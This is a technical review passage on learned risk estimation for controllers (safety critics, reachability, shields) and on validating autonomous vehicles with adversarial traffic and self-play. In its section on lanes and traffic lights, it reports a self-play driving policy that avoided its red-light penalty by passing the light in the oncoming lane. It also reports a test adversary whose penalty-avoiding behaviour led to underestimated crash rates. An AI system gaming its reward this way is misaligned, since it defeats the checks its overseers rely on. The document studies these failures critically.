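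0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.002 + 0.00098 = 0.00298.

Gusts, the rare mode, account for two thirds of the total crash risk. Halving the crash risk in gusts would reduce the total to 0.00198, while halving the risk in calm air would reduce it only to 0.00249.

Temporal-difference learning can improve its risk estimates using descents that meet a gust and land safely. Nine out of ten gust descents land safely, and a simple count records them as successes. The temporal-difference update instead moves the starting state's estimated risk towards 0.1, the risk in a gust as estimated from earlier descents.

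The learning rate α must be small enough for the estimate to average over many occurrences of the rarest important mode. With α = 0.1, a single gust raises the starting estimate from 0.003 to 0.003 + 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.003) = 0.0127. The next gust comes about 50 descents later, and by then calm descents have brought the estimate back to almost 0.001. With α = 0.001, one gust raises it only to 0.0031. The estimate then takes thousands of descents to reach the true value, but stays close to it afterwards.

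Engineers can also start rollouts in the gust mode. A thousand ordinary descents include about two crashes in gusts, while a thousand that start in a gust include about 100. This does not bias the risk learned for each state, because R(x) does not depend on how often rollouts start in x. However, disturbances after the start must still occur as often as they do in use, and engineers need the 2% gust frequency to calculate the total crash risk.

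### Safety critics

A safety critic estimates the risk of taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy afterwards. Software can therefore compare actions before it takes one. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic Q(x, a) with the rule

Q(x, a) = γ E[Q(x′, a′)]

for every state x that is not a failure, where a′ is the policy's next action. Failed states have a value of 1.

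As with rewards, the discount factor γ gives less weight to failures further in the future. This makes the solution unique even if rollouts never end, but the result is no longer a probability. With γ = 0.99 and 50 readings a second, a crash that is certain to happen in two seconds has a value of 0.37, and one that is certain to happen in ten seconds has a value of 0.007. A filter that blocks actions with a value above 0.01 would therefore allow an action that is certain to cause a crash ten seconds later.

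Srinivasan and colleagues first trained a critic and a policy on an easier task in which failures did no harm. They then used the critic to estimate the risk of actions while the policy learned a harder task. At each step, the software sampled several actions, discarded those above a risk threshold and chose among the rest. If none passed, it took the least risky one. A simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk faster fell in about 5% of attempts, roughly a third as often as without the critic. In a navigation task with two lava pits, the policy took a detour when the threshold was 0.05 and went between the pits when it was 0.2.

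Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered policy stays below the risk threshold under several assumptions, including that the critic is exactly right, that its training data cover every state and action that comes up later, and that every safe state has a safe action. A critic trained on a finite sample will not be exactly right, and the team lists unfamiliar states and actions as a subject for further work.

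A critic trained on old data can overestimate risk. Early in training, the policy takes many risky actions, so even a safe action is often followed by a fall. The critic then learns to treat the safe action as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues reduced this error by training the critic on recent rollouts, in which the filter was already blocking risky actions.

*MESA* (2021) trains a critic on a dataset of recorded transitions. In *Recovery RL* (2020), a high estimated risk activates a separate recovery policy. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. This is useful for a filter because an underestimate can cause a crash, while an overestimate usually only reduces performance. But averaging those estimates over the operational profile would overstate the failure probability.

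### Learned reachability

Reachability learning asks how bad the worst moment of a rollout will be. Let ℓ(x) be a safety signal that is positive when x violates the requirement, such as the landing drone's impact speed minus 2 metres per second. The value of a state is the highest signal from that moment on, so

V(x) = max(ℓ(x), V(x′)).

A value of 0.5 means the drone will exceed the limit by 0.5 metres per second at some point. In the worst-case version, an imagined opponent picks each disturbance within fixed limits, and a state counts as safe only if the opponent cannot cause a violation. This version suits disturbances with known limits, but it treats a one-in-a-billion sequence of gusts the same as an ordinary one. It also cannot handle normally distributed gusts, which have no maximum size.

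Learning V from single transitions can be slow, because each update moves information about a failure back only one step. If a fall comes 100 steps later, the information has to pass through 100 estimates, and each can add an error. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the network on the worst signal observed over a random number of steps, 100 on average, sometimes together with the network's own estimate for the final state.

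The method was tested on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The table shows how often each network classified a state as safe when the robot later violated its requirement. The last column is for a network trained on the final outcomes of complete rollouts, which would often be impractical to collect.

| Test | One-step learning | Multi-step learning | Trained on final outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
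| Simulation, rough ground | 60% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Real robot, pushed on flat ground | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Real robot, balls thrown at it | 72% | 31% | 23% |

The networks used on the real robot were trained in simulation. On flat ground, even the network trained on final outcomes missed one dangerous state in five on the real robot, compared with one in 1,000 in simulation. Most of that error therefore came from differences between the simulation and the real robot. Chen and colleagues suggest noisy sensors as one cause. A shorter look-ahead did slightly better in this test.

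The risk recursion also passes information back one step at a time, so it can have the same problem. A 30-second descent has 1,500 readings, and a network that has trained too briefly may underestimate the risk at the start of a descent even if it has learned the risk in the last second well.

### When some failures are worse than others

A failure probability counts a landing at 2.1 metres per second the same as one at 8, because both exceed the limit of 2. Distributional methods learn how likely each outcome is from each state, so engineers can examine the worst outcomes separately. One way to measure these is a quantile, such as the impact speed that only 1% of landings exceed. Another is the average above a quantile, such as the mean impact speed of the hardest 1% of landings. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) describe such measures as a middle ground between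 the average outcome and the worst possible one.

Suppose two policies each break the speed limit in 1% of landings, one at 2.1 metres per second and the other at 8. They have the same failure probability, but the average of the worst 1% is 2.1 for the first and 8 for the second. If the only outcomes are "crash" and "no crash", the tail average gives no information beyond the crash probability. Counting a crash as 1 and no crash as 0, a crash probability of 0.00298 gives an average of 0.298 over the worst 1%, which is the probability divided by 0.01. The 99% quantile is even less informative, because it is "no crash" and doesn't reflect the failures.

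Tail measures also need data from the tail. Only ten of a thousand landings fall in the worst 1%, and a network has to learn the average of such outcomes for every state. Srinivasan and colleagues found that their critic led to substantially fewer safety violations during learning than one distributional method, worst cases policy gradients. The comparison did not test how accurately either method measured risk.

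### Mosaic: a finite model built from recordings

Xie, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Mosaic*, also start with a black box, but they use recordings to build a small probabilistic model and calculate the risk from that. Imrie and colleagues' verification team did something similar for the delivery vehicle, and both groups used the program PRISM. Mosaic works as follows:

1. Record 20,000 simulated runs.
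2. Compress each state to three numbers and divide the range of each into ten intervals, which gives up to 1,000 cells.
3. Mark a cell as unsafe if any recorded state in it violated the requirement.
4. For each cell and each action, rounded to a whole number, count how often the system moved to each other cell.
5. If the safety margins within a cell vary too much, train a classifier to separate its safe and unsafe states, then rebuild the model.

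PRISM can then calculate, for example, the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within 10 steps. For 20 steps, engineers only have to repeat the calculation, whereas they would have to retrain a risk network.

The team built models for a cruise control, an engine's fuel control and a chemical reactor, with nine learned controllers in total. A cell's safety label matched the actual state 83% to 91% of the time for the cruise control and more than 99% of the time for the other two. This test did not check the transition probabilities, which affect the calculated risk as much as the labels do.

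Xie and colleagues used the models to decide when to switch to a conventional controller. Every five seconds, the monitor checked whether the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within ten steps was above 80%. For one cruise-control network, the share of time spent at a safe distance rose from 51% to 98%, while the share spent near the target speed fell from 91% to 64%. Safety fell from 84% to 76% for one fuel controller and from 79% to 70% for the other, because the conventional controller was less safe than either network.

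The 80% threshold is high for a safety monitor, since a state with an even chance of a violation would not trigger a switch. Each query took about 0.1 seconds. That delay hardly matters when queries come once every five seconds, but the landing drone goes through five control cycles in 0.1 seconds.

### One example, different numbers

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition of risk in the field. The next table applies the methods to the gust example. It assumes an ordinary landing at 1 metre per second and a crash at 4.4 metres per second two seconds after the estimate.

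| What the method calculates | Gust mode | Calm air |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Discounted risk (γ = 0.99) | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| Safety under the worst permitted gusts | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Average impact speed in the worst 10% of landings | 4.4 m/s | 1.03 m/s |
| Crash probability in a finite model that puts both modes in one cell | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Only the first row can go directly into an estimate of the failure probability. The worst-case method cannot distinguish the two modes, because even in calm air some sequence of gusts leads to a crash. The finite model gives the right average but cannot be used to warn of a gust.

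### Learning the probability of safe success

Fontanari and colleagues (preprint, October 2026) learn the probability that a system reaches its goal without first failing. They assume that every rollout ends in either the goal or failure, so this probability equals 1 − R(x). Their method needs observed transitions and a way to tell whether a state is a goal or a failure, but it doesn't need the system's equations or a description of the disturbances.

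The team runs a fixed policy from random starting states, stores all the transitions and trains a network on them. A second, slowly changing copy of the network supplies the targets, which makes training more stable. The team compared this method with Lipschitz Continuous Reachability Learning (LCRL), which learns whether a system can succeed under the worst disturbances within a set limit.

A one-variable example shows why the answers differ. A number x has to reach the range from −2 to −1 without going below it, and it follows

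x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + w),

where the control u lies between −1 and 1 and the random disturbance w between −4 and 4. If w is 4 at every step, x never reaches the goal from outside it, so LCRL classifies every such state as unsafe. But w is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so its values mostly cancel out over many steps. The probabilistic method found that x would very likely succeed from many of these states.

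The two larger tests used simulated robots. In the first, a drone must overtake another and reach a gate while avoiding the air that the other pushes down. The other drone's acceleration varies at random by up to 2 metres per second squared. In the second, a one-legged robot called Hopper must hop to the 50-metre mark without falling while random disturbances change its velocity. Each system has 12 state variables, but the drone dynamics are simplified. Commands set the drones' acceleration directly, so the simulation leaves out tilting and motor delays. It also treats the other drone's airflow as a region to avoid rather than a force.

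To find out which states were really safe, Fontanari and colleagues ran 4,000 rollouts from each of 1,000 states per system, or 4 million rollouts for each full check. They counted a state as successful if they could conclude with 99.5% confidence that its success probability was at least 0.99, which allowed at most about 22 failures in 4,000 rollouts. They counted a state with about 58 or more failures as unsuccessful, and anything in between as unclear. Fewer than 4.5% of states were unclear.

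In the drone race, the probabilistic method missed fewer dangerous states than LCRL at the standard settings and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. LCRL missed fewer with a stricter threshold, but its false-alarm rate then exceeded 6%. For Hopper, LCRL's median rate of missed dangerous states was about 4% higher, although the best runs of the two methods were very close. The probabilistic method had almost no false alarms.

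A true worst-case method would have raised false alarms but missed no dangerous states, because a state that is safe under every permitted disturbance is also safe under random ones. LCRL's misses therefore came from errors in learning. Fontanari and colleagues suggest that LCRL's imagined opponent may not have found the worst disturbances for Hopper. The results favour the probabilistic method over this implementation of LCRL, but they do not show how the probabilistic method would compare with an exact worst-case calculation.

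The probabilistic method was more accurate but took more computing time. On average, it took 2.8 hours for the drone race, compared with 53 minutes for LCRL. For Hopper, it averaged 8.5 hours, compared with 6 minutes for LCRL, partly because LCRL did not have to learn a policy in that test. Fontanari and colleagues think a smaller dataset might work equally well, but have not tested this.

### The variant that called every state unsafe

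The team also trained a version for Hopper that learned only from failures. This version had no goal states, so the only fixed value in training was a success probability of 0 after a fall. The network classified every state as unsafe, including the 23.6% that the rollouts showed to be safe.

Fontanari and colleagues attribute this to the missing success signal. Falls lower the estimates towards 0, and nothing raises them again, so a network that outputs 0 everywhere satisfies the training rule perfectly.

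The result may also be correct for the training rule, which had no time limit, whereas the team counted a rollout as a failure only if Hopper fell within 500 steps. If Hopper has even a small chance of falling in every minute, it will almost certainly fall eventually, so its chance of never falling is close to 0 from any state. A discount factor avoids this problem, as it does in Srinivasan and colleagues' critic, but the output is then a discounted risk. Adding the remaining time to the state would also avoid the problem, because every rollout that survives to the limit would count as a success, and it would keep the output a probability.

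### A shield triggered by learned risk

In a final experiment, a shield used the learned probability to switch Hopper from its normal policy to a backup. The normal policy had been trained for speed without disturbances, while the slower backup had been trained with them. The network estimated the backup's probability of success from each state. At every step, the software simulated 100 possible next states under the normal policy and averaged the network's estimates for them. If the average fell below 0.99, the backup took over.

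Hopper had to travel 6 metres without falling. The table gives the average number of successes in 100 runs, with the standard deviation across 11 repetitions of the test. The network had trained only at the middle noise level.

| Maximum disturbance (m/s) | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.1 ± 1.6 | 97.1 ± 5.2 |
| 0.15 (training level) | 97.2 ± 4.2 | 90.8 ± 7.7 |
| 0.20 | 91.0 ± 8.3 | 83.1 ± 10.0 |

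The shield cut failures from 9.2 to 2.8 in 100 at the training level and from 16.9 to 9.0 in 100 at the highest level. The experiments did not include runs with the backup policy alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required switching between the two policies.

The shielded success rate at the training level was still below the intended 99%. Fontanari and colleagues attribute this to the normal policy, which took Hopper into states that were rare in the network's training data. The switching rule may also have contributed. Suppose each step of the normal policy has a 90% chance of leading to a state from which the backup always succeeds, and a 10% chance of leading to one from which it succeeds 90% of the time. The average success probability is 99%, so the shield allows every step. Hopper eventually reaches one of the worse states, and the backup takes over with a 10% chance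 of failure.

The shield also has to simulate the next step 100 times before every action. A real robot would need an accurate onboard simulator that runs faster than the robot moves, which brings back some of the modelling problem. A safety critic avoids this simulation because it takes the proposed action as an input.

### Too few failures, and jumps that disappear

A network cannot learn about failures that never occur in its data. In the gust example, a dataset of 1,000 ordinary descents has a 13% chance of containing no crash in a gust. The network would then learn that gusts are harmless, and the training data would not reveal the mistake. Starting more rollouts in gusts solves the problem only if the engineers already know that gusts are dangerous.

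Networks also smooth out abrupt changes in risk. At the parapet, the true risk can change from 0 to 1 within 2 millimetres, but a network may spread that change over several centimetres, so its estimate is too high on one side of the edge and too low on the other. Farther from the parapet, random gusts make the true risk smoother, because a small difference in the drone's position matters less than the gusts to come. The error is therefore largest just before the collision, and the recursion uses those estimates as targets for all the earlier states.

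Hopper's foot repeatedly hits the ground, so the method can handle some jumps. But the test checked only whether the success probability was above or below 0.99, and it did not deliberately sample states near a jump.

A missing input has a similar effect. If the drone cannot sense whether it is in a gust, the best possible estimate at that reading is 0.00298 in both modes. This estimate is correct on average, and engineers could still use it to estimate the total failure probability. But a shield that relied on it would treat a dangerous gust like calm air.

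### A changed policy or different conditions

Learned risk estimates apply to only one policy. If engineers retrain the landing drone to descend faster, the old estimates are no longer valid, even though the machine and the weather are the same. The estimates also become wrong if gusts get more frequent or a motor wears out, because both change how likely each next state is. Changing the distribution of starting positions does not affect the true risk of each state, but it can take the drone into states where the network had little training data.

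*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reduces the dependence on the policy by estimating the safety of "options", which are longer-lasting instructions such as "drive to the next junction". The estimate for an option does not depend on how the higher-level policy chooses between options, so engineers can train the critic on data from one higher-level policy and use it with another. They would need new estimates if the machine started carrying out an option differently.

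### Very small probabilities

Training a network to minimise squared error does little to make its estimates of small risks accurate. If the true risk of a state is one in a million and the network outputs one in a thousand, the estimate is a thousand times too high, but its squared error is only about a millionth. Estimating a risk of 0.4 as 0.5 gives a squared error 10,000 times as large. Fontanari and colleagues' network also has no built-in limits on its output, so it can produce a success probability slightly above 1, which would mean a negative risk.

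Their check is of little use for such small risks, because a threshold of 0.99 only separates states with more than a 1% chance of failure from those with less. Showing that one state's risk is below one in a million takes three million failure-free rollouts, so showing this for 1,000 states would take three billion.

### Checking the estimate with new rollouts

A low training error does not mean the learned risks are correct, because the error mostly measures whether the estimates agree with each other. If every recorded descent ended safely, a network that outputs a risk of 0 for every state would have zero training error. The failure-only variant for Hopper could also reach a very low training error while misclassifying every safe state.

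Engineers therefore need to freeze the network and run new rollouts not used in its training. For the gust example, they could run 10,000 descents from the operational profile. If the learned starting risk of 0.00298 is right, about 30 should crash, with the count usually between 19 and 41. Sixty crashes would show that the estimate is far too low.

They can also check whether the network estimates the risk of individual states correctly. Among states with an estimated risk of about 0.1, roughly one in ten should lead to a crash. For this test, they should pick only one state from each rollout, because the 1,500 readings from a single descent all have the same outcome.

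Engineers then estimate the overall failure probability from the new rollouts, and they need as many as they would without the network. Learned risk can reduce that number if engineers use it for importance sampling. The ideal method chooses each disturbance with probability proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the risk of the state it leads to. In the example, 0.02 × 0.1/0.00298, or 67%, of simulated descents would enter the gust mode, instead of 2%. Importance weights correct for this difference, so errors in the learned risk make the estimate less precise without biasing it, as long as they do not rule out a dangerous disturbance. But calculating the weights requires the probability of each disturbance, which engineers did not need to know to train the network.

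## Autonomous road vehicles

How often a car crashes depends heavily on what other drivers do. To estimate its crash rate, engineers can record real traffic, model how likely each manoeuvre is, and simulate the car among vehicles that follow the model, using importance sampling to make dangerous encounters more frequent. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) took all these steps in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, then tested a real car on a track.

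### A traffic model from recorded driving

The team built its traffic model from two large driving datasets at the University of Michigan. Every 0.1 seconds, each surrounding vehicle changes lanes to the left or right or takes one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s², with probabilities that the model sets for the current situation. The team replaced the driver models that come with SUMO, the traffic simulator, because they never crash.

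The probability of a whole rollout x is then a product:

P(x) = P(s₀) × P(u₀ | s₀) × P(u₁ | s₁) × …

Here sₖ is the position and speed of every vehicle at step k, and uₖ is the set of the surrounding vehicles' actions. This is an operational profile for traffic in the form that importance sampling requires.

In the basic experiment, a simulated self-driving car called AV-I drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. In ordinary simulated traffic, it crashed about once in 6.3 million drives. The team wanted to estimate this rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, which takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million drives.

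### Why rare crashes defeat ordinary training

Reducing that number requires the surrounding vehicles to behave dangerously at the right moments. In earlier work, the team found that changing a few manoeuvres was enough, but chose them with hand-written rules. The 2023 study used reinforcement learning instead.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails to learn how to cause crashes because so few steps in a drive affect whether one happens. After each rollout, the algorithm adjusts the probability of every action in it according to the result. A 400-metre drive at 30 metres per second has about 130 steps, and perhaps only one of them affects whether the car crashes. The adjustments for the other steps average out to zero over many rollouts, but in any finite sample they add noise that can outweigh the useful adjustment. Most rollouts also end without a crash, so they contain little information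 about how to cause one.

Dense reinforcement learning removes the uninformative steps from the training data. Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if none of the surrounding vehicles' possible actions would change the expected outcome. They delete these states and connect the remaining ones as if each critical state led directly to the next. They prove that this leaves the average adjustment unchanged and never increases its variance. If 1% of states are critical and the adjustments are about equally variable in critical and uncritical states, the variance falls to at most 1% of its former value. The team defends the assumption of roughly equal variability only for early in training.

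Nobody knows exactly which states are critical, so the team used a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second or so to identify them. If this estimate misses a critical state, training loses information about it.

The team compared the dense and ordinary methods on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and received a reward of 20 for each crash. The dense method discarded 80.5% of rollouts entirely and 99.3% of all steps. It learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary method, which used the same algorithm but kept all the data, made no progress. In one of the crashes, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes into the car. The dense method discarded the 28 steps in between because they were uncritical, so the training data linked the two manoeuvres directly.

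### The adversary as a proposal distribution

To estimate a crash rate, Feng and colleagues trained a more restrained adversary. At each critical moment, a formula selects one vehicle and one dangerous manoeuvre, and the network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre. All other vehicles follow the traffic model.

Suppose a driver has a 1 in 10,000 probability of cutting in at a certain moment, and the network raises this to 0.2. If the driver cuts in, the rollout's weight is multiplied by 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. If not, it is multiplied by 0.9999/0.8, or about 1.25. At uncritical moments the factor is 1, so most factors are 1, which helps avoid the unstable weights of the F-16 example.

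The network receives a penalty for each crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. A crash has a large weight if it is much rarer in the test than in real traffic, so the network can reduce the penalty by causing such crashes more often in the test. It could also avoid the penalty by never causing them. When the network collected its own training data, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. The team therefore collected the data with a fixed rule that tried the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments.

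With the trained adversary, the test needed an average of 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. The car crashed in 0.32% of the drives, and each crash counted on average as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. The reduction factor was about 2,400 at a simulated German roundabout and 940 for 25-kilometre motorway trips. These figures exclude the training of the adversary, for which the team used 500 processor cores.

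The weighted crash rates agreed with those from 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. Those drives contained only about 37 crashes, so the reference value has a standard error of about 16%, and the comparison for each type of crash is even less precise. The agreement shows that importance sampling reproduced the traffic model's crash rate, but not that the traffic model is correct.

### A real car among virtual traffic

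For the track tests, the team used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on a 4-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The other vehicles were simulated in SUMO, which tracked the real car's position and sent it theirs by radio. The average delay was 33 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves about a metre.

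The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on the motorway loop and 117 at Mcity. The team calculated that reaching it in ordinary traffic would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests respectively, more than 100,000 times as many.

That factor depends on a simplified traffic model. With the model based on recorded driving, the team would still have needed around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so on the track they used simple driver equations plus some randomness instead. The resulting crash rates are for this artificial traffic. The model based on recorded driving gave factors of about 1,000 to 2,400, all in simulation.

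The track tests did not cover perception either. The team drew virtual vehicles into the car's camera images, but the driving software took their positions from the radio messages. The car's motion, computers and communications were real. The car used a conventional planner, so the experiment did not test a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues also point out that they mainly varied the road layout and the moving vehicles, two of the six groups of conditions in a common scheme for describing driving scenarios. Weather is one of the groups left out.

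The study became a starting point for later work on learned test environments. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive tests, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the study as evidence that learned methods can actively expose failures. Better traffic data are also becoming available. CCAT, a research centre that helped fund the study, reports in its notice *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* that sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit record vehicles and pedestrians for Mcity's simulations.

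### What one manufacturer's engineers use

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked engineers at a car company which research methods help them. The paper does not name the company, but two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars. Four engineers proposed 12 questions about testing. Five engineers, only one of whom was in the first group, then rated the questions from 1 to 5. Two questions tied for first with 4.4. Both concern end-to-end driving systems, in which a single network produces a planned path from sensor data. The engineers wanted to know how to test such systems and how to argue that the testing is complete. The credibility of simulators and the sim-to-real gap came next, with 4.2.

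The researchers searched four databases and selected 17 papers from 1,389. They then presented the papers to 21 engineers. Sixteen of the papers describe ways to generate dangerous scenarios, and only one deals with completeness. The 17 papers do not include Feng and colleagues' study, so the review does not assess dense reinforcement learning.

The engineers said they already use techniques similar to subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo. They also test with scenarios based on real driving data, though many of these are recordings they cannot easily modify. Because they were training planners with reinforcement learning themselves, they were interested in a method that trains several surrounding vehicles together. They were sceptical of two other learned testers, whose scenarios they considered hard to interpret or unrealistic.

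The engineers' main objection to subset simulation was the number of dimensions. Even a simple scenario has many variables, and they said it was often unclear which ones a study had included. For example, eight vehicles that each choose an action every 0.1 seconds make more than 1,000 choices in a 13-second encounter. Feng and colleagues reduce this problem by altering only a few of those choices. Their method does not reduce the number of conditions that someone has to model, such as rain, glare and worn road markings. Another such condition is the colour of a pedestrian's clothing, which sometimes made the engineers' perception software miss the person partly or completely.

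The review covers one company, and the engineers commented on the papers in a workshop without trying the methods. The review is good evidence that statistical methods for rare failures have reached industry, but it does not show how accurate the company's estimates are.

### Policies that learn by driving among copies of themselves

In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself, so the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used this method in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), with a simulator called Gigaflow. A single network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each has its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some drive cautiously, some tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten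 days.

The policy used no human driving data but beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. In long simulated drives, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For these drives, the team reduced the random disturbances, made every vehicle prioritise safety, and used copies of the policy for all the other road users. The figure therefore comes from traffic without the careless people who cause many real crashes.

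In the same paper, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The Apple team judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault, and attributed most of the others to faulty simulated drivers or to scenarios that began with vehicles already overlapping. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the total distance was under 4,410 kilometres, or less than 900 kilometres per avoidable collision. This is over 3,000 times worse than the result among cooperative copies, but it is not a road crash rate either, since the scenarios include many difficult interactions and some perception errors.

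The team also tested how closely the simulated traffic resembles human driving. The policy scored 0.62 on a standard realism measure based on Waymo's recordings, better than several models trained on human data. This score is weak evidence of how often the simulated drivers make rare, dangerous mistakes, because it measures general resemblance to human driving.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) independently tested the approach. They trained two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use one in a real car. On three sets of routes in CARLA, their policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. Their better policy had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as Gigaflow's, and lost most of its points for breaking traffic rules and failing to complete routes.

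This was not an exact replication. The networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, and the better one had 57 years of simulated experience, compared with 9,500. The result neither refutes nor confirms Apple's figures, but it shows that the method does not automatically produce a lawful driver at smaller scale.

The Tartu policies also needed variety in the simulated vehicles. They made no meaningful progress in CARLA, because they steered too much or too little, until the team randomly varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10%. The team also varied the tyres' friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3. Although Tartu has snowy winters, that range excludes the snowy and flooded roads in the earlier braking example.

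Other groups have tried to make self-play policies drive more like humans. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only for reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people, and rewards policies for resembling a model of human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of recorded human driving to the training. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for training entirely on synthetic maps.

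Self-play policies usually receive exact positions instead of camera images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained such a policy, used it to train a second network on simple images of coloured boxes, and then adapted that network's perception to real images. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the adapted network had the best average score of the systems compared, 38.5 against 38.1 for the runner-up. It still completed only about half of each route on average, and on the hardest routes it did worse than a system trained on human driving.

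### Lanes, priority and traffic lights

Driving also involves discrete decisions, such as which lane to take and who goes first at a junction. Sisask and colleagues tested several of these decisions directly on the Tartu map.

| Decision | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lane for a turn | 128 starts in the wrong lane | One turn from the wrong lane |
| Right of way | 63 conflicts between a main road and a side road | No collisions; the main-road car gave way in 59% |
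| Pedestrian waiting at a crossing | 64 scenarios | Car stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walking across | The same 64 scenarios | Car stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71%, drove in front in 15% |

The right-of-way result shows why a low collision rate in self-play can be misleading. The car on the main road had priority but gave way more often than not. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one of the 63 conflicts. The two cars avoided each other because they ran the same policy. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait and might not brake.

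The policy had no reward for giving way, because the map did not distinguish give-way signs from stop signs. It was penalised for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lanes entering the junction, so the car sometimes avoided the penalty by driving into the oncoming lane and passing the light there. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team examined. In the other 84%, the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA counts as a violation if the car is not yet fully in the junction. The training simulator and CARLA thus defined a red-light violation differently. Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, although its traffic lights seem to work in much the same way, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

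Feng and colleagues' traffic model takes the frequency of discrete events such as lane changes from recordings. In the Tartu training, by contrast, all the traffic lights are off in half of the runs and, in the rest, change at random after 0.5 to 10 seconds. This exposes the policy to many combinations of signals, but not in the proportions found in real traffic.

The studies contain even less evidence about fallback manoeuvres. Feng and colleagues measure whether a crash happens and how severe it is, but not what the car does next. In the Tartu training, a large enough collision penalty ends the run for that vehicle. A policy trained or tested this way would rarely or never have to choose between staying still and pulling over, as the car in the Cruise collision did. The Tartu policies also could not escape some deadlocks. In 17% of CARLA scenarios the car became stuck, sometimes facing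 an oncoming vehicle with neither giving way. The engineers in Song and colleagues' study considered deadlocks less urgent than collisions.

### Simulators learned from data

Some developers now use a neural network to generate the simulated world itself. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces camera images and lidar data. In one example, the simulation begins with a real event and continues with generated images as Waymo's software avoids a vehicle going the wrong way. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the company uses such worlds to train its driving technology on unusual scenarios.

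Waymo calls the results "hyper-realistic", but this is the developer's own description. An independent test would have to check whether the driving software makes the same decisions and mistakes in simulation as it does with real sensor data. A company spokeswoman told TTNews that the model makes it possible to explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". This is useful for finding failures, but there are no recordings of those situations to compare with the simulation. The fleet's data give only an upper limit on how common they are, based on the distance driven without meeting one.

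### Simulated rates and road mileage

The table converts the main simulated results to distance per event and compares them with figures for human drivers that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite.

| Driver and setting | Distance per event | What counts as an event |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow among copies of itself | More than 3 million km | Collision or leaving the road |
| AV-I on a simulated two-lane motorway | About 2.5 million km | Crash |
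| Human drivers, United States | 829,000 km | Crash reported to the police |
| Human ride-hail drivers, San Francisco | 24,800 km | Crash |
| Gigaflow in recorded scenarios | Less than 900 km | Avoidable collision that was the policy's fault |

The two crash rates for human drivers differ by a factor of 33. City traffic explains some of the gap, and differences in how crashes are counted probably explain more, since many minor crashes are never reported to the police. A developer could therefore make the same simulated crash rate look better or worse than human driving by choosing which human rate to compare it with. For a fair comparison, the simulated and human rates must cover the same roads and use the same definition of a crash.

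Feng and colleagues also cite public data from California's 2021 reports, in which state-of-the-art autonomous vehicles had about one disengagement per 80,000 kilometres. A disengagement occurs when a person takes over or the system switches off. They compare this rate with the human crash rate to suggest that the vehicles were less safe than human drivers, but acknowledge that critics consider disengagement rates biased. The comparison is weak because many disengagements would not have led to a crash, and a safety driver may prevent crashes that would otherwise have occurred.

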